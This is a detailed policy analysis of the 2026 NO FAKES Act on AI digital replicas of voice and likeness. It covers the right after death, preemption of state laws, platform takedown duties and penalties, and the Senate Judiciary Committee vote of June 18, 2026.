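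The clause does not give the label a veto over the artist. A replica violates the right only if the right holder did not authorize it, so a singer who approves an AI duet normally makes it lawful, even if her label objects. If she has given the label an exclusive license to her replica, however, both count as right holders, and the bill does not specify whose permission controls or whether the label could sue her for using her own cloned voice. Rothman raised the same question about the 2024 bill. The 2026 bill also has no rule for dividing the money if the artist, her label and a distributor all sue over one song.

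### How long the right lasts after death

The term after death is the same as in the 2024 bill. If a singer died on March 1, 2027, the first ten years would end on March 1, 2037, and twelve five-year renewals would extend the right to its limit on March 1, 2097. Unlike the singer, her heirs could sell the right outright, including to a company with no connection to her.

For each renewal, the heirs would have to state under penalty of perjury that there was "active and authorized public use" of her voice or likeness in the last two years of the expiring term. The first renewal would therefore depend on use after March 2035. The Copyright Office would publish the registrations in an online directory, which would help a filmmaker find out whom to ask for permission.

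A recording artist's heirs can easily meet the use test. Under a sentence the committee added, they only need a recording or film in which the artist is readily identifiable to be commercially available. If one of a singer's old albums is still for sale in 2035, her heirs have met the requirement, even if the label keeps all the money and nobody has ever made a replica of her. The Tennessee law has almost the same sentence. Streaming services keep old recordings on sale at very little cost, so most professional singers' estates could hold the right for the full 70 years by filing a form every five years.

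This partly answers Rothman's complaint that the bill rewards families who sell a dead relative's performances over those who would rather not. A singer's children could now refuse every AI duet and keep their right, as long as her albums stay on the market. A schoolteacher's children usually have no albums, so unless they find some other authorized public use, their right would end after ten years. Federal law would then no longer stop anyone from publishing a realistic fake of their mother.

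Rothman also warns that an inherited right over a famous voice could be worth so much that heirs might have to license the voice to pay the tax on the right, even if they would rather not.

The right would cover people who died before the bill became law. If someone died at least ten years earlier, the estate could register within 90 days after the law took effect, provided it could show authorized use in the two years before enactment. Elvis Presley died in August 1977, so if Congress enacted the bill in 2027, his estate could register based on his records and films and renew until August 2047.

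### Which state laws would survive

The preemption clause displaces state-law claims over a person's voice and visual likeness "in connection with a digital replica" when the replica appears "in an expressive work". It keeps the two large exceptions of the earlier bills. The first covers state claims that existed on January 2, 2025, whether they come from statutes or court decisions, including claims over cloning tools. The second covers state statutes of any date on sexual or election-related replicas.

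NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argues that this fails to create the uniform national standard the sponsors promised. It says the bill only adds federal rules to existing ones, and that companies would still have to comply with dozens of conflicting state laws. Someone might sell an AI song online that imitates a living singer without her consent.

If the singer lives in Tennessee, she could sue under both the federal law and the ELVIS Act, which took effect six months before the cutoff. Donaldson and Byte Back both read the clause this way, though Byte Back says only that the Tennessee law would "likely" survive. If the singer died in 2027, the federal right would end by 2097, but the right under the ELVIS Act can continue for as long as her recordings stay on sale. A company that released a new song in her voice in 2098 would not be liable under federal law but might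 still lose in Tennessee. Since a song on a streaming service is normally available in every state, its publisher would have to plan for the Tennessee rule.

Suppose she lives in Montana. The governor signed that state's law on May 13, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the Montana Legislature's *HB 513* (2025), she can sue anyone who intentionally publishes a computer-generated copy of her voice "for commercial use", knowing that it is a copy and that she did not authorize it. The NO FAKES Act would displace her claim over the song, because a song is an expressive work and Montana passed its law too late to be exempt. She would mostly gain, because the federal right doesn't depend on commercial use and guarantees her at least $5,000 if she wins. Under the Montana law, she could recover only her losses and the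 other side's profits.

Her heirs might do worse. Montana protects them for 20 years after her death without requiring them to show use. If she died in 2027 and they failed to renew the federal right in 2037, Montana law on its own would have protected them until 2047. The preemption clause has no exception for federal rights that have lapsed, so they could end up with neither a federal nor a state claim.

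The singer's state claim would probably survive, despite the state law's date, if a Montana car dealer used her cloned voice in a radio commercial. The bill does not define "expressive work", but the term probably excludes ordinary advertising. That reading would also preserve much of an even newer Washington State law, which took effect on June 11, 2026, a week before the committee's vote, according to Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026). The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5886* (2026) lets people sue over a "forged digital likeness" in merchandise, advertising and fundraising, and few of those uses are expressive works.

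NetChoice is right that the bill would not produce one national rule, but its figure of "dozens" is harder to confirm. Only eight states have statutes specifically on AI replicas, and some of those came after the cutoff. The number reaches dozens only if it includes older right-of-publicity and privacy laws, most of which never mention digital replicas. The bill leaves courts to decide whether claims under those laws are claims "regarding a digital replica".

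The sponsors answer that they are promising something smaller. On the day of the committee vote, as in May, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn described the bill as preempting "future state laws regulating digital replicas", not existing ones. Even that description is inexact, because the clause would also displace claims under laws already in force, like Montana's, and would leave states free to pass new laws on advertising, sexual material and elections. Roll Call quotes Coons calling the bill a "real compromise" and Blackburn calling it a critical part of the "one set of rules for AI" that the country needs. Neither senator explains in these remarks how a single set of rules fits with the survival of the ELVIS Act. The reason it survives is probably political, since Blackburn represents Tennessee and was running for governor there, and it is hard to imagine her sponsoring a bill that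 wiped out the state's best-known AI law.

Overlapping laws are a nuisance, but businesses already know how to handle them. Hughes, discussing the same wording in an earlier version of the bill, expected federal and state claims to exist side by side, as they do in trademark law. Companies that would like fewer rules complain about the overlap, but so does Rothman, who wants stronger protection for performers. Rothman called the 2024 clause "disappointingly limited" because it did so little about conflicts between state laws, and the clause's main exceptions are still in the bill.

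## Platform duties, takedown and penalties in the 2026 bill

Victims of a fake usually want it removed more than they want damages, and only the platform can do that quickly. The committee's June text prohibits two kinds of conduct, lets victims sue over them, and offers platforms a safe harbor if they remove material after a complaint. Much of the opposition to the bill concerns that last provision.

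### Publishing a replica

The bill prohibits displaying, distributing, transmitting or otherwise making available to the public a digital replica that the right holder did not authorize. As in the 2025 bill, making one in private is not a violation, although Donaldson extends liability to people who merely "produce" a replica. Disclaimers are not a defense, so labeling a replica "AI-generated" doesn't protect the person who posts it. The right holder has three years to sue from the day they discovered the replica or should have discovered it.

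The prohibition specifically covers companies that supply recordings to streaming services. A distributor that knowingly delivered a fake Drake song to Spotify could be liable along with the person who made it.

### Tools for cloning particular people

The second prohibition covers AI tools that meet any one of three tests kept from the 2025 bill: the product's main purpose is to copy specifically identified people without authorization, it has little other commercial use, or its maker markets it for such copying. A general image or video generator normally meets none of them, because its maker hasn't singled out anyone to copy. It could meet the marketing test if the company paid an influencer to advertise it as a way to make Tom Hanks appear to say things he never said.

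None of the three tests depends on what a tool is capable of, so Inserra (2026) is wrong to write in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that the bill would outlaw building "a tool capable of making" an unauthorized replica. His example is an app that animates old photographs without permission from everyone in them, and he says that anybody in a photograph could get the app shut down. The app would probably pass all three tests, because its maker doesn't know whose photographs people will upload. But the bill lets people send takedown notices about tools as well as videos, and an app store that wrongly keeps a prohibited tool can owe $750,000. A store might remove a lawful app to avoid that risk, so Inserra's example works better as a criticism of the takedown procedure.

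Voice cloners that work from a short sample are a harder case. The customer uploads a minute of somebody's speech, and the program reads any text in that voice. The program exists to copy specific people, but the customer identifies them, not the company, and the bill does not specify who must identify them. The company would have a good argument that many customers clone their own voices or have permission, but the argument would be less persuasive if most customers did neither.

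A website that mainly distributes prohibited tools cannot use the safe harbor at all.

### What a defendant must know

As in the earlier bills, an individual is liable only if they know, or willfully avoid knowing, that the material is an unauthorized digital replica. Someone who shares a fake video of a senator because they think it is real has not violated the bill. If they later learn it is fake, they can still avoid liability by deleting it as soon as they can. The same rules apply to companies other than online services.

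For platforms that host other people's material, the 2026 bill keeps the more lenient rule of the 2025 bill, under which liability depends on a formal notice or a court order. Without one, the text protects platforms even if they know a replica is unauthorized, although the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn describes them as liable if they have "knowledge" of this. For example, if a YouTube employee watches an obvious fake of Tom Hanks selling dental insurance, YouTube is not liable for it until it receives a court order or a notice from Hanks or someone entitled to act for him.

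The bill's wording for sites built around user uploads is not limited to material that users upload. Read literally, it might protect a site that posted its own fake, up to the point when someone sent the site a notice. The sponsors probably did not intend this.

### Three classes of platform

The bill divides online services into three classes. The table shows what each must do to keep its safe harbor and avoid the highest damages.

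| | Sites mainly for user uploads | Music services with many user-uploaded songs | Other services that register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Video-sharing sites, social media | A streaming service that also hosts listeners' own songs | Search engines, app stores, cloud storage, online shops, web hosts |
| Register an agent with the Copyright Office | Required | Required | Voluntary |
| Remove the item or link in a valid notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
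| Remove later uploads of the same material | Yes | Yes, for users' songs | No |
| Have a policy of closing repeat violators' accounts | No | No | Yes, except search engines |

The bill's text requires a policy on repeat violators (last row) only of the services in the right-hand column. This is surprising, because one would expect YouTube to need such a policy more than a web host does. Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a guide from the adult entertainment industry's trade association, instead lists the policy as a duty of platforms in general.

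If an upload site or music service hasn't registered an agent within 90 days of the law taking effect, courts will presume that it did not try in good faith to comply, which exposes it to the highest damages. Registration is optional for search engines, app stores and other services. If they register, they are liable only after a formal notice; otherwise they fall outside the bill's definition of an online service.

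Under both the May and June texts, a service outside the definition that has actual knowledge of a replica avoids liability if it removes the material as soon as it feasibly can. The same rule seems to apply to recordings that labels deliver to a streaming service, since consumers did not upload them. NetChoice nonetheless objected on the day of the markup that the bill "remains silent" on how services outside the definition should handle claims once they have actual knowledge. A better objection would be that the meaning of "actual knowledge" is unclear. An email from a stranger may or may not be enough to give a cloud storage company actual knowledge that a customer's video is fake and unauthorized. This uncertainty gives such companies a good reason to register.

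### A disputed video, step by step

Suppose the bill is in force and a comedian uploads to YouTube an AI video of his mayor singing about the potholes she never repaired. The video looks real and she didn't authorize it, but he thinks it is satire.

On March 1 the mayor sends a notice to YouTube's designated agent. She identifies herself and the video, gives her contact details, and signs the notice physically or electronically. She must also declare a good-faith belief that the video is an unauthorized replica and that none of the bill's exclusions for satire, news and similar uses applies. This declaration is not made under penalty of perjury. If someone else sent the notice for her, that person would have to swear that they had the authority to act for her, but not that the video was unlawful.

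YouTube must remove the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible for that provider". Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill sets no deadline in hours, so a small forum with one volunteer moderator could presumably take longer than YouTube. YouTube must also take reasonable steps to promptly tell the mayor and the comedian that it has removed the video.

**Later copies.** YouTube must then remove new uploads of the same video that match its digital fingerprint. It can choose any matching technique that makes it "effectively certain" that different material will not produce a match. The duty covers only later uploads of the same material, so it is much narrower than Inserra claims when he says platforms would have to find and remove "all other current and future content containing that replica". If a political commentator plays ten seconds of the mayor's song in a half-hour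 program, an ordinary file hash will not match. YouTube could choose software that recognizes excerpts and might catch the commentator, but the bill would not require it.

The comedian can contest the removal with a counter-notification, but he has more to do than the mayor did. He must give his address, phone number and email, and sign on paper in front of a notary, in person. The Free Speech Coalition points out that the DMCA accepts an electronic signature. Under penalty of perjury, he must state that the removal was a mistake and assert that the video is not a digital replica, that its use is authorized, or that an exclusion or other defense protects it. If he relies on satire, he must briefly explain why the exclusion applies. He must also agree that the mayor can sue him in his local federal court.

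If YouTube receives the counter-notification on March 8 and wants to restore the video, it must send the mayor a copy, so she learns who the comedian is and where to find him. YouTube cannot restore the video before March 22.

If the mayor sues before the two weeks are up, the video stays down, and she doesn't have to persuade a judge of anything first. If she sues later, YouTube would have to remove the video a second time. The bill contains no rule on when the video can return if the comedian wins.

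### Whether a contested video comes back

The bill does not guarantee that a platform will restore material if nobody sues within 14 days. Donaldson writes that in this case "the content is restored", and Blackburn has described the procedure in the same way, but the rules on waiting and restoring apply only where a platform receives a counter-notification and "opts to replace" the material. Platforms that choose to restore it must wait at least 14 days, and they have no deadline. YouTube could receive the comedian's notarized form, hear nothing more from the mayor, and leave the video down permanently without losing its safe harbor. Inserra is right on this point, but overstates the fingerprinting duty.

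The DMCA does not order platforms to restore material either, but it gives them an incentive to. It protects a platform from its own users' claims over a removal, but a platform that receives a valid counter-notification keeps that protection only if it restores the material on schedule when the complainant doesn't sue. The incentive is fairly weak in practice, since most platforms' terms of service let them remove nearly anything. Manatt describes the NO FAKES Act's counter-notification as modeled on the DMCA, which is accurate for the paperwork, but the Act has no equivalent incentive to restore material afterward.

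Platforms might restore many videos anyway. A platform that forwards the counter-notification and waits the 14 days keeps its safe harbor, even if a court later finds the video unlawful. But leaving the video down is just as safe and takes less work. YouTube needs its creators, so it may routinely restore contested videos. A search engine has no such relationship with the owner of a small website, so it has less reason to do so. Donaldson's description may therefore prove true of some platforms, but only as company policy, and uploaders could not insist on it. Congress could fix this by deleting the words "and opts to replace" and requiring restoration when nobody sues.

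### What violators owe

The fixed amounts are the same as in the 2025 bill. They work out as follows in some simple cases:

| Case | Fixed damages |
|---|---|
| A student knowingly posts three fake videos of a classmate | $15,000 |
| A film studio knowingly uses an unauthorized replica in one film | $25,000 |
| A platform meets all the safe-harbor conditions | Nothing |
| A platform tries in good faith to meet its duties but fails with one video | $25,000 |
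| A platform makes no good-faith effort and shows a video 40 times after a notice | $200,000 |
| The same platform shows it 150 times or more | $750,000 |
| A company other than a platform sells one prohibited cloning tool | $25,000 |

A popular video could get 150 views in a few seconds, so for most videos that people care about, the penalty would in practice be the $750,000 cap.

A victim could instead claim her actual losses, plus any profits the violator made from the replica that aren't already counted in those losses. An actor who lost a $2 million endorsement contract because of a fake advertisement would claim that loss rather than accept $25,000. Courts could also order violators to stop, and could add punitive damages for willful violations involving, for example, malice or fraud.

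Legal fees may matter more to ordinary people than any of this. If the mayor wins, the court must order the comedian to pay her reasonable attorney's fees. If he wins, she pays his only if the court decides she did not sue in good faith. Defending a lawful video could therefore cost him more than the $5,000 he would owe for an unlawful one.

Under the bill, a platform with a registered agent owes only actual damages if it had an "objectively reasonable belief" that the material was not a digital replica. This would help a platform that mistook a fake for a genuine recording or for the work of a human impressionist. The provision would not apply to the mayor's song, because everyone agrees that the song is a digital replica. The dispute is over whether the satire exclusion covers it.

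In June, EFF and nine other civil society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the free-market R Street Institute, made this one of their main objections. They wrote that the bill does not protect a platform's judgment about satire, parody, commentary or news, and that a platform that guesses wrong faces penalties of up to $750,000 per work. They are right about the lack of protection, but they leave out the $25,000 tier for platforms that made a good-faith effort to meet their obligations. It is unclear whether a platform would qualify for that tier if it read a notice carefully, decided that the video was satire and left it up. It would have considered the notice, but it would also have deliberately declined to do what the safe harbor requires.

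*The Real Costs of the NO FAKES Act* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, calculates that 1,334 uploads could cost a service more than $1 billion. The arithmetic is correct (1,334 × $750,000 = $1,000,500,000), but a service would owe that much only if it received valid notices about 1,334 unlawful works, failed to deal with any of them, showed each at least 150 times, and made no good-faith effort. If it had made a good-faith effort, it would owe about $33 million in fixed damages for the same failures, and it would owe nothing if it had removed everything on time.

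### What compliance would cost

CCIA estimates that complying would cost $1.64 million in the first year for a startup with 10 million user files, 1 million new uploads a month and $8.7 million in capital. That is 19% of the startup's capital. The total includes $500,000 to fingerprint existing files, $600,000 a year to fingerprint new ones and $540,000 a year to process notices.

CCIA's estimate was for the 2025 bill, but the fingerprinting duty has hardly changed, and the estimate overstates its cost. The duty covers only later uploads, so the startup would not need to fingerprint its existing files. CCIA also assumes an outside vendor that charges five cents a file, while the bill would accept a cryptographic hash, which any programmer can compute for almost nothing. The remaining $540,000 is for notices, and assumes that one upload in every 200 draws a notice, or 5,000 a month, at 15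 minutes of staff time each. CCIA gives no evidence for the one-in-200 rate. At 500 notices a month, the cost would be $54,000 a year.

The estimate may still be realistic for companies that want to do more than the law requires. Victims will complain again about altered copies that a hash misses, and a platform may buy better software to reduce those complaints. Large companies can spread that expense over far more users.

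### False notices

Under the bill, anyone who knowingly misrepresents something important in a notice, such as by claiming that a genuine recording is fake, owes either $25,000 or the injured party's actual damages plus certain legal costs, whichever is greater. The same penalty applies to a false counter-notification. The legal costs provision refers to the "recipient" of a notice, which is normally the platform, so an uploader who wins might not recover attorney's fees.

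Whether this deters anyone depends on what counts as knowing. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) reports that a federal court in Massachusetts accepted takedown notices from copyright holders who subjectively believed in their claims, even if the belief was unreasonable and self-serving. That reading of the DMCA protects anyone who sincerely believes their complaint. EFF, which represents the journalists, plans to appeal.

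The NO FAKES Act is somewhat stricter. A sender who fails to consider in good faith whether the material is an unauthorized replica, or whether an exclusion applies, has made a knowing misrepresentation. This should discourage companies from sending thousands of automated notices that nobody has read, but it would do little to deter the mayor. Politicians who dislike a video about themselves will often sincerely believe that no exclusion applies, and the bill does not require that belief to be reasonable. If the mayor thinks about satire for a minute and sincerely decides that the song is just an insult, she has considered the question.

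### Identifying anonymous uploaders

The mayor can seek the comedian's identity without waiting for a counter-notification, because the bill keeps the 2025 procedure for getting a subpoena from a court clerk. To get one, she files a copy of her notice, a draft of the subpoena, and a sworn declaration that she is seeking an alleged violator's identity and will use it only to protect her rights under the law.

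Inserra contrasts this with civil cases, where a judge usually requires substantial evidence, weighs the speaker's interests, or does both before ordering a platform to unmask someone. Here the only evidence is the mayor's own notice. She doesn't have to sue afterward, and the bill doesn't require anyone to warn the comedian before YouTube names him. A comedian who performs under his own name may not mind being named, but an anonymous city employee could lose her job.

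Victims need some way to identify anonymous uploaders. A woman whose face appears in a scam advertisement can't sue the scammer without a name, and she may not be able to afford a lawyer, so a fast, cheap procedure helps her most. But the bill could have kept most of that benefit while giving the uploader a few days to object before a judge.

### Would platforms remove too much?

NetChoice argues that the penalties create "a dangerous financial incentive" for platforms to remove lawful material. It compares $750,000 for failing to comply with $25,000 for "good-faith compliance". This comparison understates its case, because the $25,000 is for platforms that tried to comply and fell short, and a platform that complies fully owes nothing.

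In the mayor's case, YouTube would lose perhaps a few dollars in advertising by removing the song. If it keeps the song up and is 99% sure that a court would find it lawful, the 1% risk would still cost it an average of $250 at the good-faith rate, or $7,500 at the cap, before legal fees. Few videos earn a platform that much. YouTube might keep the song up out of principle or to please its users, but it has a financial incentive to remove it even when the notice is almost certainly wrong.

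Supporters don't really dispute the incentive. MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026), from a Nashville trade publication, lists among the bill's benefits that platforms can avoid liability by promptly removing unauthorized deepfakes. Supporters reply that the new counter-notice process will correct improper removals, and the sponsors also present it as a safeguard. They could add that speed matters. A fake recording of a teacher using a racial slur can end her career in an afternoon, while a satirist whose video disappears for three weeks has usually suffered less. This is a reasonable defense of removing material before reviewing it, but it depends on the review actually happening.

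Experience with copyright notices suggests that mistakes would be common, though it doesn't show how common. Inserra cites studies in which false or improper reports range from 5% to 70%. The range is so wide that the researchers probably examined different kinds of notices and defined "improper" differently. Even at 5%, a platform that received 20,000 notices a month and obeyed them all would make 1,000 wrongful removals a month.

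CCIA reports that uploaders dispute fewer than 1% of automated copyright claims, and that up to 60% of the disputes end in the uploader's favor. Out of 100,000 claims, that is fewer than 1,000 disputes and at most about 600 successful ones. These figures don't establish that fewer than 1% of all claims are wrong, or that more than half are, because people are more likely to dispute bad claims than good ones and nobody checked the undisputed ones. They do show that very few people contest a removal or claim, even when they don't have to visit a notary.

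Another CCIA figure comes from a complaint system closer to the one the NO FAKES Act would create. At one company, more than 6% of the videos that people tried to remove through a public web form in 2024 were targets of abusive copyright requests. Automated claims mostly come from companies with large catalogs, but anyone can fill in a web form, and the Act would give everyone a right whose violation they could report. A single false notice can also do damage if it comes at the wrong moment. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes how one briefly took down an article about a search-optimization firm.

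Inserra also mentions Europe's "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask Google to remove search results about themselves. He says Google's data suggest about half of these requests are improper. He means this as a warning about the NO FAKES Act, but it also suggests that a large company can sort good requests from bad ones when the law lets it refuse. Under the NO FAKES Act, platforms have much more room to doubt that something is a digital replica than to decide that it is satire.

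The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule should eventually provide better evidence because it also concerns depictions of people. But it has applied only since May 2026, and six months is a short record. Requests to remove intimate images also rarely require deciding whether something is satire or news, so a low error rate there would be weak evidence about cases like the mayor's song.

The over-removal objection is therefore strong for material like the song, where the replica is obvious but its lawfulness is debatable, and weak for scam advertisements and fake confessions, which would probably make up a large share of complaints. The counter-notification can help an uploader who persists, but it does little for one who has no time to visit a notary, and nothing if the platform chooses to leave the video down. Extending the reasonable-belief rule to the exclusions would reduce over-removal itself,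 because YouTube could leave up a video it reasonably considered satire and owe the mayor only her actual losses if a court disagreed.

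## The committee vote of June 18, 2026

The Judiciary Committee met at 9 a.m. on Thursday, June 18, with eight nominations and three bills on its agenda. It approved six judicial nominees by 12 votes to 10, with every Republican in favor and every Democrat against, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026). It approved all three bills, including the NO FAKES Act, by voice vote.

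The committee first adopted the substitute by unanimous consent. The result sheet labels it a "managers'" amendment, the usual name for a package of changes that a bill's leading sponsors negotiate beforehand. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Coons and Blackburn held dozens of sessions with colleagues and interested groups to work out the details. Grassley reported the bill on June 24, which put it on the Senate calendar as No. 446. The version printed that day made minor wording changes to the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). Some accounts give a July date, which comes from later press coverage. *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (Siler, 2026), for example, appeared on July 13 but correctly dates the vote to June 18.

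### What "unanimously" means here

Coons called the result "a unanimous vote", and most supporters and news reports used similar words. No member was recorded as opposing the NO FAKES Act, not even Mike Lee, a Utah Republican who criticized it. This is a little more informative than usual, because members could have their opposition recorded in a voice vote. The result sheet lists Lee as "Nay" on the other two bills, both about cameras in courtrooms, which also passed by voice vote.

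The sheet doesn't show who said "aye" or who was present. Three Democrats (Durbin, Hirono and Booker) voted by proxy on all eight nominations, so they may also have been absent for the vote on the bill.

The bill's 15 cosponsors are eight Republicans and seven Democrats, but its support on the committee leaned Democratic. Counting Coons, seven of the committee's ten Democrats and four of its twelve Republicans sponsored it. Those 11 sponsors were half of the committee's 22 members, so in a recorded vote with everyone present they would have needed at least one more vote, because a tie defeats a bill.

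According to The Washington Times, members described the voice vote as a show of goodwill for the work so far, despite their worries about free speech. Weld (2026) reports in *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* that the senators with First Amendment concerns thought those concerns could be resolved before the full Senate voted. The voice vote is therefore good evidence that nobody wanted to stop the bill in committee, but much weaker evidence of how those senators would treat the same text on the floor, where Cruz blocked it three months later.

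### What the substitute changed

The main differences between the two texts are these:

| | Introduced in May | Adopted in June |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental resemblance to a real person | No special rule | No liability if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the person lacks either public recognition or a commercially valuable likeness |
| Video games | Games count as user-uploaded material | What players make or customize inside a game does not count |
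| Forced transfer of a living person's right | Not mentioned | Barred, including through bankruptcy, liens and court orders |
| Who signs an adult's license | The adult or a representative | The adult |
| Use that lets heirs renew the right | Not defined | Includes the continued sale of a recording or film |
| People who died 8 or more years before enactment | No special procedure | Special registration |

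**Coincidental resemblance.** A company that uses AI to invent a face for a game character may accidentally produce the face of a real person, such as a dentist. Under both the May and June texts, the company wouldn't be liable at first, because it wouldn't know that the face belonged to anyone. Under the May text, it could have become liable if it kept the character after the dentist complained. The June text protects the company if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the dentist either isn't publicly recognized or has a likeness with no commercial value.

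Roll Call describes this as a rule about people who aren't famous, but the text is slightly broader. It would also apply to a judge whom everybody in town recognizes if no advertiser would pay to use her face.

A film-credit disclaimer about resemblance to real persons would not help the company, because under the bill it is not evidence of coincidence. The company would need better evidence, such as a record of the instructions it gave the AI program. The bill doesn't address cases where the program was trained on photographs of the dentist. The company could then argue that nobody chose him, and he could respond that the resemblance was still not accidental.

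The rule does little to prevent takedowns. The sender of a notice must declare that the exclusions for satire, news and similar uses don't apply, but doesn't have to address coincidence. The dentist could therefore honestly send a notice, and the uploader would have to raise coincidence in a counter-notification, which the June text expressly allows.

Coons said on the day of the vote that everyone deserves protection, whether "you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington". Under the bill, Swift could object to an accidental double, but the eighth grader probably could not. The new rule would not apply, however, if a classmate deliberately copied the eighth grader's face.

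**Video games.** In May, an online game in which players build and share characters might have counted as a site mainly for user uploads, the class with the heaviest duties, but it probably would not now. If its publisher also chose not to register an agent, the fixed damages for a knowing violation would be $25,000 per work, and the publisher could avoid liability by removing a replica promptly after learning of it.

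Replicas of the players are not exempt, so someone who knowingly shares a realistic, unauthorized copy of a basketball star inside a game can still be liable. A clip of that character on YouTube would probably count as an ordinary upload, because it is no longer part of the game. The committee removed the word "game" from the list of uploads but kept "other similar material", so it is unclear how the bill would apply to a site where hobbyists upload whole games.

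Five days after the vote, S&P Global (2026) quoted Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, warning that people could lose their likeness rights in bankruptcy or debt collection. The bill's June text had already ruled out losing the right itself in either way.

In her other, stronger example, a larger company buys an app like FaceTune to get the likeness rights its users have granted. The bill prevents the users' own rights from being transferred, but it has no rule against a license passing to the new owner of the business that holds it. The bill's limits on licenses would still apply.

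The protection also ends at death. The bill then allows ownership to pass "by operation of law", so creditors of a singer's heirs could presumably take the right to her voice.

The June text requires adults to sign their own licenses, with no exception that lets a guardian or someone with power of attorney sign for a performer who can't. The family of an actor with advanced dementia might therefore be unable to license his replica until he died. A court might accept a guardian's signature as the actor's own, but the bill doesn't say so. For children, a representative can still sign with a court's approval.

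The new sentence that counts the sale of a recording as use does not quite fit the renewal form, where heirs must still swear that "the right holder has engaged in" active use. If a label sells a dead singer's albums and his daughter has no part in the business, she has not engaged in that use herself. The committee presumably meant to cover her, and the Copyright Office could clarify this because the bill lets it resolve ambiguities in the registration rules.

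The bill's text applies the new registration procedure to people who died from eight years before enactment back to the bill's limit of 70. Roll Call, however, says the procedure is for people who died in the ten years before enactment.

If Congress enacted this text on July 1, 2027, it would take effect on December 28. Prince died in April 2016, so the first ten years after his death would have ended before the law existed, and under the May text his estate would already have missed its chance to renew. The June text would give the estate until March 27, 2028 to register, on the same terms as Elvis Presley's. Tom Petty died in October 2017, so his first ten years would end between enactment and the effective date, and his estate could use either the special procedure or the ordinary one. James Dean would have no federal protection because he died in 1955, more than 70 years ago.

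Among smaller changes, the committee replaced "unauthorized digital replica" with "unauthorized use of a digital replica" in most places. If an actor licensed his replica for a film and the studio then used it in a car commercial, the studio could have argued under the May wording that he had authorized the replica. The June wording makes clear that the question is whether he authorized that use. The committee also removed "produced" from the exclusions, which fits a bill that no longer penalizes producing a replica in private. Rep. María Elvira Salazar's office, in *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), nonetheless lists people who "knowingly create" replicas among those victims could pursue under the bill.

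The May version of the bill required an uploader with a foreign address who filed a counter-notification to consent to being sued in any federal district where the platform could be found. The June version also changed this rule, so that the uploader consents to being sued in any district where the uploader can be found. There may be no such district for someone who lives in Toronto and never visits the United States, so that consent might be of very little use to a victim.

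The committee left the penalties, the notary requirement and the list of exclusions essentially unchanged, and platforms could still choose to keep contested material offline. Apart from the coincidence rule, the substitute therefore did little to address concerns about lawful speech.

### What the senators said

Coons told the committee that the bill protects "what's most personal to us", our voice and likeness, at a time when AI can make people appear to say and do things they never did. Blackburn argued for a national standard that would protect artists, students and everyone else. She also said the bill excludes commentary, satire, parody and news "from being removed". The bill's text exempts them only from liability, and a platform that receives a notice can still remove them.

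Klobuchar presented the bill as building on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican and former state attorney general, stressed scammers and predators in her office's *Senator Moody Advances NO FAKES Act Out of Committee*. Senator Peter Welch's office, in *Welch Calls for Support to Advance Bipartisan "NO FAKES Act"* (2026), also describes the bill as letting artists sue companies that use their copyrighted works to train AI models, but neither version of the bill contains such a provision.

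A week before the vote, Blackburn's spokesperson told Roll Call that the senator was also negotiating with the White House over a larger AI package that would displace some state laws and include the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification requirements.

Four senators who did not sponsor the bill let it advance but wanted changes. Lee said the text raised "potentially significant concerns regarding free speech" and offered to work with its supporters. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, called legislating in this area "complicated and fraught with peril". His example of satire that the law must protect was a set of AI-generated campaign ads from Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, also wanted stronger speech protections before the full Senate took up the bill.

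The fourth, Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, said the bill had improved substantially, including on some free-expression issues, but he wanted its duties to be "appropriately tailored" for streaming services, game developers and platforms of all sizes. Narrower duties or lower penalties could give these businesses much of what they want. Lee, Cruz and Schmitt might instead need changes to the exclusions or the takedown procedure, which are harder to negotiate because every added protection for speakers can slow the removal of a fake. The result sheet lists no amendment other than the substitute, so none of the four put a specific fix to a vote.

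### Who supported and opposed the bill

Senator Marsha Blackburn's office listed 38 endorsing organizations on the day of the vote, most of them from music, film, television and publishing. Earlier in June, SAG-AFTRA had organized an open letter signed by more than 16,000 members. According to Salazar's office, the letter warned that Americans would remain vulnerable to fraud, exploitation and unauthorized replicas until a federal law was in place.

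In *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee*, the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, welcomed progress toward what it called the first comprehensive federal protection against digital replicas. The bill has been the academy's top lobbying priority since 2024, and The Washington Informer reports that more than 200 Grammy winners and nominees went to Capitol Hill this year to argue for it. The Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, said in its *MPA Statement on Senate Judiciary Committee Advancing the NO FAKES Act* (2026) that the bill would protect against deceptive replicas while respecting creators' constitutional rights.

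Other supporters were more concerned about trust in the person depicted. The American Medical Association's *Senate panel passes NO FAKES Act; AMA urges Congressional approval* says that people already use AI to impersonate trusted voices and promote unproven treatments, which can endanger patients. The bill addresses this problem fairly well when the fake copies a real doctor, but it would not cover an invented doctor who doesn't resemble a real person. The National Association of Broadcasters made a similar argument about local journalists, whose audiences may stop trusting them if fakes become common (NAB (2026)).

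Technology companies were divided. YouTube still held that platforms need the person depicted to come forward. TikTok had praised the bill in May as a "clear, federal standard" against the misuse of AI. OpenAI and IBM also remained on the list of supporters. Amazon and Adobe, which had joined in 2025, were not on it, though that alone doesn't show they had changed their minds.

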